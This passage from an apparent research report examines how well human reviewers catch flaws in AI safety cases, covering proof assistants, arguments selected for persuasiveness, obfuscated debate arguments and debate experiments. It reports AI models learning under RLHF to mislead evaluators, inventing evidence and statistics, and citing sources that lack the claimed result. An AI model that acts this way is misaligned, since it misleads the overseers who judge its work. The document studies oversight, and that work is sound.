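Training readers may also work better than rewriting documents for them. Hodds and colleagues describe earlier attempts to make proofs easier to follow. When researchers arranged a proof in levels, with the main ideas at the top, students summarised it better but did slightly, though not significantly, worse on other questions. Students who got computer slides with recorded explanations later remembered less than students who had studied the plain text for the same time, perhaps because they did less of the reasoning themselves. Reviewers could also reason less for themselves when a safety case is very well explained.

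### What referees check in practice

Research papers are much longer than the proofs in these experiments, and peer reviewers, called referees, seldom check every line. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on over 100 referee reports and other documents. Referees typically know which parts of a proof are critical and check those in detail, along with anything that looks suspicious. They also consider the author's reputation, including any reputation for sloppy work. Papers often have only one referee.

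When referees find a problem, it is usually a step they can't follow rather than a plain mistake, and they ask the author to fill the gap. The author usually can, but occasionally has to withdraw the paper. Gaps are unavoidable, because a proof with every detail written out would be too long to take in, but serious errors can hide in them. Two of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem spent a whole summer on it and emailed Wiles questions every day, which is far more attention than most safety cases get.

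Editors don't believe that refereeing guarantees correctness, but they still value it. One referee said that it "adds a bit of certainty". The editors rely on other mathematicians to find the remaining mistakes in important papers when they use the results. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 book that listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Later use is less likely to expose mistakes in a safety case, because few outsiders build on its details. By the time someone finds a mistake, the system may already have caused harm.

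Checking the critical places in a proof works well only if the referee can recognise them. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and asked at least two experts to referee each of the 39 solutions. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems with at most minor errors. But the referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions were meticulous about routine steps and vague about the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader who judged the solutions by how careful most pages looked would have been badly misled.

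### What proof assistants change

Mathematicians can now hand much of this work to a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step of a formally written proof. The writer has to put the theorem and its proof into a programming language. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic from its axioms, earlier results or stated assumptions. It applies the same checks regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

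Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). In July 2026 he heard that Sol, an OpenAI model, had answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck had asked whether the same rule holds for more general objects called group schemes. Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule.

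The proof came as a 12-page document. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a version in Lean. Four hours later another AI model, Fable, had written one, 1,076 lines long. Buzzard first made sure that the code would not do anything harmful to his computer, and then needed less than five minutes to check three things:

- The theorem used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so that "group scheme" meant what mathematicians mean by it.
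- The theorem said that a counterexample exists.
- Lean accepted the proof.

Buzzard did not have to follow any of the steps in the argument, but Lean could not have done the first two checks for him. If Fable had used a subtly wrong definition, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of a different statement.

An earlier case shows why it matters to read the statement. In May 2026 a company called Logical Intelligence put into Lean a ChatGPT-written counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean verified only that the counterexample works if a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. The proof of that theorem takes over 100 pages, and nobody had yet put it into Lean. Mathematicians already accepted the theorem, so the assumption was harmless, but someone who knew only that "Lean checked it" would have thought it had checked everything. A month later, a mathematician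 at OpenAI used Sol to produce a version without the assumption. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of code, far more than any referee could read.

Buzzard also asked AI models to write an exposition of some classic papers, read through the result, and missed an error. The exposition described a standard construction wrongly, and at a workshop another company's AI tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims.

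### Why safety arguments don't fit

A developer could easily write the argument for the coding assistant in Lean. The first premise would be that the assistant failed all 40 exercises, and the second that an assistant that fails all 40 does not raise the risk of break-ins. The conclusion follows from these premises, so Lean would accept the proof. Lean doesn't check whether premises about the world are true, so it would accept the proof even if the scoring script were broken and criminals found the assistant very useful.

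Safety arguments are also harder to check than proofs because they rely on everyday terms. Selden and Selden distinguish mathematical definitions, which create their concepts, from everyday definitions, which describe something that already exists, such as democracy, and may describe it badly. A group is whatever meets the definition of a group, so that definition can't be wrong. "Useful to a criminal" and "safe enough" are everyday terms. A developer can define either one precisely and still leave out the cases that a reviewer should worry about. Buzzard could rely on mathlib for the meaning of "group scheme", but there is no comparable library for harm.

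Parts of a safety case can still be formalised. Lean could check statistical calculations, such as the probability that an assistant with a given success rate fails all 40 exercises. Engineers can also prove that a small piece of software, such as one that controls who can use a system, meets its written specification. These proofs save reviewers work and rule out some kinds of error. But somebody still has to decide whether the specification covers what attackers might try, and whether the 40 exercises resemble a real break-in.

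## What happens when an argument has been selected to persuade?

In most of the studies so far, the flaws were accidental or planted by an experimenter. The *BMJ* papers, for example, had not been rewritten until reviewers stopped objecting. But a developer whose safety case fails review will normally revise it and try again. The developer could also ask an AI system for 50 drafts and submit the one its own staff find most convincing. This can cause problems even if everyone is honest, because both processes select drafts that convince people, and some drafts convince people only because their flaws are hard to see.

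### Fifty attempts

Suppose a reviewer misses only 5% of flawed arguments, which is far better than most reviewers in the *BMJ* trial did. If a developer submits 50 flawed arguments, and the reviewer's chance of missing each one doesn't depend on the others, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. That chance passes 50% by the 14th argument.

The table gives the same calculation for other reviewers. The first two rows use the shares of untrained and self-taught *BMJ* reviewers who did not recommend rejecting the second paper.

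| Flawed arguments the reviewer misses | Chance of accepting at least one of 10 | Chance of accepting at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (untrained *BMJ* reviewers) | 94% | over 99% |
| 8% (self-taught *BMJ* reviewers) | 57% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Cutting a reviewer's miss rate from 24% to 8% is a big improvement if the developer gets one attempt, but it makes almost no difference over 50 attempts. To keep the risk of accepting a flawed argument at 5% over 50 attempts, a reviewer could miss only about one in a thousand, and no training described so far comes close to that. Limiting the developer to 10 attempts would reduce the risk more than halving the reviewer's miss rate, which would still leave a 72% risk over 50 attempts.

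Repeated attempts also make an acceptance less informative. If a reviewer accepts 80% of sound arguments and 5% of flawed ones, one acceptance multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 16. But if we know only that at least one of 50 drafts was accepted, the odds rise by only about 8%, because the reviewer would accept at least one of 50 flawed drafts 92% of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the developer only rewords an argument with the same flaw, a reviewer who caught it once will probably catch it again. In the extreme case, the reviewer either always sees the flaw or never does, and the chance of it getting through is still 5% after 50 attempts. A reviewer who remembers rejecting 49 versions will also be somewhat suspicious of the 50th.

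Dependence can also help the developer. A reviewer who explains each rejection tells the developer what to fix or hide. If the miss rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of an acceptance within ten attempts is 63%, compared with 40% if it stays at 5%.

The problem may be worse when AI systems write the arguments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that training an AI system on reviewers' verdicts concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 96 out of 100 flawed drafts have an obvious flaw, which the reviewer catches 99% of the time, and the other four have a subtle flaw that the reviewer never catches. The reviewer misses only about 5% of the drafts, but about four-fifths of those missed have the subtle flaw. If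 the developer then trains the system to write more drafts like the ones that got through, the reviewer will miss about 81% of the next batch, despite being as skilled as before. A miss rate measured with seeded errors can therefore be far too low for arguments that have already been through some selection.

The same paper warns that AI outputs may be more alike than the work of different people, because AI systems share training data and often the same underlying model. This similarity makes it less likely that at least one of 50 drafts gets past a reviewer. But it is a problem if a safety case relies on several analyses to check one another. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of missing the flaw in each of five independent analyses, the chance of missing all five flaws is about 3 in 10 million. If all five analyses contain the same mistake, the chance is 5%.

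### Is checking easier than producing?

A reviewer could still keep up with a tireless author if checking an argument were much easier than producing one. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether it is, because many of them hope to hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results.

Paul Christiano, who worked on debate at OpenAI, expects checking work to be easier than producing it in many fields. For example, he says that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, doubts that unaided people could reliably reject bad alignment proposals from very capable systems. But he is optimistic that people with AI assistance will be better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

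Leike also thinks that wrongly rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because an AI system can produce more. This is reasonable, but only if the system produces good proposals fairly often. A very strict reviewer might accept 10% of sound arguments and 0.1% of flawed ones. If half of the submissions are sound, about 1% of the accepted arguments will be flawed, but if only one in a hundred is sound, about half will be.

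John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offers a counterexample from computer science in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The task is to produce a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is generally easier than producing because they have in mind problems such as passwords, where checking is easy by design. Checking is unsurprisingly easier than producing if we consider only problems that are easy to check.

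The counterexample shows that checking isn't always easier, but it matters less when the reviewer can refuse to decide. Christiano replied that if he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't follow, he would send it back and ask for one that more obviously halts. Other commenters objected that the program came without a proof that it halts, and that checking normally means checking a solution together with its proof. A safety case is supposed to provide that kind of proof. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so an argument too tangled to check fails.

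This reply works only if a clear argument exists. A simple program that halts always exists, but a system may be safe for reasons that nobody can explain simply. A reviewer who sends back every argument that is hard to check might then never approve anything. The author may also be good at making a bad argument look obviously right.

Wentworth thinks the difficulty comes from adversaries and from claims about every possible case. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because the verifier has to rule out every attack. Safety cases often make claims about every possible case too. Christiano agreed about software but pointed out that a particular security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, so AI systems could look for holes and people could check what they report. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious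 code, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once they were explained. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the examples that fooled them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Another commenter noted that even if a critic keeps finding problems, you never learn that none are left.

Both have a point, but about different tasks. Christiano's examples are about recognising a flaw when somebody points it out, which is the job of a judge in a debate. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a system also has to judge whether the search for flaws was good enough.

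Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, makes a more general argument. People evolved to judge arguments from other people, so their judgement can withstand about as much cleverness as a human persuader has. A system that searches much harder for statements people rate highly will find ones that exploit weaknesses in that judgement. He compares this to early search engines, which ranked pages by how often they contained a keyword. That worked until spammers wrote pages that repeated a word such as "omelet" over and over.

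Let how good an argument looks be U = V + D, where V is how good it really is and D is the reviewer's error. If V and D are independent and both follow a bell curve centered on 0 with the same variance, an argument's expected quality is half its score, so one that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Searching harder for high scores still produces better arguments, though on average they are only half as good as they look. If the errors have ten times the variance of quality, an argument that scores 11 has an expected quality of only 1.

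So in this simple model, selecting for persuasiveness never makes arguments worse. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires rare cases in which the reviewer's error is enormous, and an author who searches hard enough to find them. He thinks this is nearly certain for something as complicated and poorly understood as a human brain. That is plausible for a very powerful system, but the argument doesn't establish how much search it would take, so it doesn't show that a reviewer will fail against 50 drafts or against today's AI systems. Asking reviewers to judge one small step at a time might leave less room for manipulation, as it does in mathematics.

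In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how well people can evaluate work depends on how they can test it. In some fields, progress means improving a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In others, such as biology and physics, researchers have to interpret their findings but can run experiments or use formal methods such as mathematical proof. People have a good record of evaluating work in both kinds of field. In philosophy, political debate and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have kept disagreeing for a very long time.

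By this standard, a safety case is only partly empirical. An outsider could rerun the 40 break-in exercises in the case for the coding assistant, and researchers could test experimentally whether people do better with the assistant's help. But no experiment can show that the developer's list of hazards is complete. Carlsmith considers any safety case for an AI system that does alignment research to be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk.

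Carlsmith also notes that when people judge a colleague's work, they usually have some evidence beyond the work itself that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may have much less such evidence about an AI system, so a reviewer would have to rely more on the argument itself.

Carlsmith's position is the most useful of these for planning a review because it identifies where the danger is greatest. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness is most dangerous when reviewers can judge a claim only by reading, and does little harm if someone will test the claim.

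### Flaws that nobody can locate

Critics can't always find the flaws that Christiano hopes they will point out. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe trials in which people debated physics questions before a judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, though nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it has no prime factors picks some number X and argues:

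1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore, it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but an honest critic could reliably identify a false one only if they could factor the number. Otherwise, the critic can only insist that there is an error somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the critic's valid proof that the number isn't prime.

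Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that a missing objection therefore means little. They were more worried by the arguments about physics, where nothing seemed to give the dishonest ones away. Anyone can build such an argument step by step:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
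3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat the process with the new claim.

After enough rounds, the author is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. The author doesn't need to know which steps are false, and an author who doesn't know can't reveal the error under questioning.

Checking a random sample of an argument's steps doesn't help much. If one step out of 100 is false, a reviewer who checks 10 has a 10% chance of finding it, and one who checks 50 has a 50% chance. The other 99 steps would pass, as every step would in a sound argument.

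Sound arguments can be long too, so distrusting all long arguments would mean distrusting some sound ones. When Barnes and Christiano began to set out an honest argument in full, they had around 30 steps before they were halfway through. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even if each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

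This obstacle differs from a lack of skill because a course can teach a reviewer to judge each step better but can't give them time to check a thousand steps. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. Safety reviewers could ask for the second kind, such as an argument that gives three separate reasons, each sufficient to show that a system is safe. If one reason contained a hidden error, the other two would still show that the system is safe.

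They also observe that experts are justifiably confident about many things they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert may correctly sense that a safety case is wrong but be unable to say where. A regulator will overrule that expert if it accepts only specific objections, but if it acts on every hunch, it will also reject sound cases that are complicated.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by having the opponent estimate how likely the claims are to be true, rather than find the false one. So far this is a theoretical result about computation, and it doesn't show that a human judge could use such estimates well.

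### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on selected arguments, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's wrong answers harder to catch. Developers commonly train models this way. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

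In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. People earned more for correct verdicts.

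Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the students' own checks.

| Task | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
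|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the first reward model, people's error rate on the reading task rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Greater leniency alone can't explain this, because about half of the answers were right, and someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong only about half the time.

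The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they didn't fail for lack of effort. But the wrong programs now tended to pass the tests students thought of, had fewer of the errors students looked for first, and were harder to read. In the reading task, the earlier model had sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. The later model was more consistent and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

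Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model writing the answers received only the start of each passage, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound right instead.

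Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model. With a newer language model and full access to the passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the earlier sign of trouble, reward rising while accuracy fell. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't test any people. The programming result may therefore hold up better, though many of the programming problems were cut short too. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either.

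The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it shows what can happen when the judge selecting answers can't see the facts. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on whether its answers were correct, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

When developers revise a safety case until it satisfies colleagues who see only the document, they select for plausibility. Revision is more likely to make the case true if those colleagues can open the test logs and rerun the tests.

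### Persuasion by newer models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study measured changes in political opinion, which differ from decisions to approve a flawed safety case. But if making arguments more persuasive generally makes them less accurate, reviewers who check facts may catch some heavily selected arguments that readers who judge only the reasoning would miss.

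Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied something closer to a reviewer's task. Psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, it was always right, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer.

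In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, it was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer.

| Students' situation | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, and learned the correct answer after each question | 95% | 61% |
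| Unsure, and learned nothing | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, and learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, and learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

Students who got no feedback trusted an adviser that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Safety reviewers usually get no feedback either.

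Feedback helped students decide how much to trust the adviser, but it apparently didn't help them judge its arguments. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, the adviser was right about the fifth question half the time. Students switched in 76% of cases when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

Students did better on questions where they were confident at the start. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, students in the first two experiments switched their answers on those questions 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 57% when it was wrong. If each refusal to switch counts as a rejection, d′ is roughly 0.8, compared with about zero for the questions they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure know too little about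 a question to notice false statements. If so, knowing the subject would protect a reviewer better than a general course on persuasion.

In the third experiment, some students saw a message stating the adviser's answer without any argument. This message changed 17% of their answers to the final question, while a conversation with the adviser changed 42%. The students had been right and the adviser was wrong, so the arguments did considerable harm. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best.

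These students were not professional reviewers, and their conversations in the first experiment lasted a little over a minute on average. An engineer with two weeks and a stack of test logs should do much better. The AI model, GPT-4.5, was old by the time the results came out, and newer models may be more persuasive. Nobody had selected GPT-4.5's arguments by trying them on similar people first.

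### How far do expert judges agree?

Experiments like these need questions with known answers. The conceptual questions in a safety case have no known answers, so at best researchers can check whether careful people agree about the arguments.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the text, how successfully it attacks that target, and how clear it is. They assume that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about whether an argument for it is good.

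One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the objection fails, although it sounds right. A better critique objects to the second premise, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

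To measure agreement more carefully, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They first worked separately, then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours over two meetings and for some more time in writing. They agreed not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, using a weighted mix of the scales. These distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

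Some of this convergence was inevitable, because discussion brings people together whether or not they are right, and each person's final ratings are part of the average. But Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this brought her distance from the final average down from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to where the raters ended up. She could also consult AI models' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with the second look. Selden and Selden's students also improved greatly when they reread the proofs. A second look takes little effort, so a review could require one.

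The large disagreements were mostly about what a text or critique meant and how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Only some were about whether a line of argument was correct. Discussion settled nearly all of them, including one in which the raters held opposite views on a critique's conclusion. In one of the three that remained, raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. In another, they had different intuitions about an example, and in the third, they disagreed about whether the author had already allowed for the objection. Better training in logic wouldn't have settled any of these three. A developer could prevent some disagreements like these by stating exactly what the safety case claims and which objections it already accounts for.

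Six people who know one another's work and have time to talk may agree much more than a typical group of reviewers. Their material was also easier to judge in one respect. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while AI-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a judge could do quite well by relying on style. An author who selects arguments for persuasiveness would remove that clue first.

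## Does an appointed opponent help people find the flaw?

Adversarial review assigns someone to attack the argument, in the hope that reviewers will recognise flaws they would not have found alone. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate, who had to argue against declaring a candidate a saint, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, but people still use the name for anyone whose role is to argue against a plan, whatever they think of it themselves.

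### Devil's advocates in groups

Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocates in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who had not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that earlier research also supports dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent must also propose an alternative. Groups did better with either technique than when they relied on experts and nobody argued.

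The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an opponent who is only playing a part works as well as one who means it. Nemeth describes the first test of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and all favoured a low sum. The messages on their screens were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

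Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides, but those who had faced a devil's advocate had come up with more thoughts defending their own position, even though a devil's advocate is meant to make people question it.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the number and quality of the solutions people thought of for a management problem. An accomplice typed the same comments in every group with an opponent. Sincere dissent again worked better than a devil's advocate, even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what they were arguing.

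Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether people found a flaw. The injury case had no correct answer, and a safety reviewer doesn't need a long list of creative solutions. Nemeth's results also don't contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate could easily be better than no opponent but worse than a sincere one. Schwenk made the first comparison, and Nemeth was mainly interested in the second.

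Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report this pattern for something closer to safety review, the tendency of groups to look for information that supports what they already prefer. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency, but real disagreement reduced it more. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, in which including someone who had preferred a different option beforehand did more to prevent a one-sided search than appointing a devil's advocate. Frey and Schulz-Hardt add that the tendency is stronger in groups with a directive leader, which is a concern if the head of a company is impatient to release a product.

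An organisation can also combine real disagreement with an appointed opponent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both. A regulator could therefore choose reviewers who already disagree about a system and ask one of them to lead the criticism.

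However, Nemeth's opponents could only follow a script. An opponent with access to the test logs might discover that the coding assistant's scoring code was broken, and that discovery would count just as much if they had looked only because they were told to.

### Debate before a judge

In the debates Irving and Askell wrote about, two sides defend different answers and a judge picks one. Because one side has to win, judges can't improve their scores by becoming more suspicious of everything, as they could in most of the experiments on training. If their accuracy rises, they have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

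Early experiments used difficult questions about long texts. The debaters knew the text, but the judge had not read all of it, much as a developer knows more about a system than a reviewer does. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

The first results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, but seeing both didn't help the judges. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges still did about as well without any arguments.

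In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result. Their debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, and judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes with a single human adviser happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who knows the text can bring that evidence up. If this explains the gain, the opponent helped by supplying facts, and the judges may have reasoned no better than they did with a single adviser.

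Two newer studies measured people's accuracy before and after they heard from AI models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known developments in science and technology. In the second study, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three short statements.

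| Study | Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Two opponents | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opponents | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' debates probably overstates the benefit of an opponent. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was likely to improve somewhat anyway. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Roughly pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%. The final scores in the table, 57.6% with an opponent and 48.8% without, could also differ by chance. But the COVID-19 study also suggests that an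 opponent helps, so the benefit is probably real, at roughly ten points over a single adviser who is wrong half the time.

Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. When Carro and colleagues instead combined judges' separate verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after. Reviewers could therefore record their verdicts separately before they meet. However, the discussions lasted ten minutes at most, whereas Cooper and colleagues' raters talked for seven or eight hours and settled most of their disagreements.

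### Rhetoric with an opponent in the room

Proponents of debate hope that an opponent will expose empty rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and four detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and were not allowed to invent any. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier or to include professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to the facts it had opened with. They did this as often for the side that was right as for the side that was wrong.

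The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, and the true effect is probably between 3 and 14 points. The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

This is a harsh test of debate, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the jargon or the fallacy. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. The result shows that just having an opponent doesn't cancel out rhetoric, but a live opponent who can respond to it might do better.

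Overall, only about 52% of the judges identified the culprit, and they did no better in debates without tricks. The stories were hard, partly because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the debates may still have helped.

Judges who said they were familiar with the trick used in their debate fell for it as often as the others, and experience of judging debates didn't make judges more accurate. About 30% of judges could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They had sided with that side less often than the other judges had (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). This is to be expected, because the side using the trick was right about the culprit half the time.

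The two 2026 studies also differ on how often confident judges were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. In the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A board should therefore be careful about giving extra weight to the reviewer who sounds most confident.

Neither study shows whether judges improve with practice. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate. Liu and colleagues gave everyone a practice round and told them the answer immediately, but had no comparison group that skipped the practice, so its effect is unknown.

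### What the judge already believes

In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser lowered accuracy most among people who started with mainstream beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 63% to 56% with one adviser, but rose from 64% to 71% with two opposing advisers. When the single adviser argued against their initial view, their accuracy fell from 66% to 53%. An opponent can therefore help even a reviewer who starts out right, by keeping a one-sided argument from changing their mind.

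Safety reviewers have a different problem, because they know which answer the developer wants and may think the developer is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, point out that experiments with an adviser who is wrong half the time can't show the effect of such trust. A judge who always believes that adviser will score 50%, while one who always believes an adviser who is right 75% of the time will score 75%, which is much harder for a debate to beat.

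In the first test, 192 people answered difficult questions after chatting with an older AI model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw its best arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The second group didn't beat the model, though it didn't do significantly worse either. These debates had only one turn and no rebuttals, so the results are weak evidence against longer debates.

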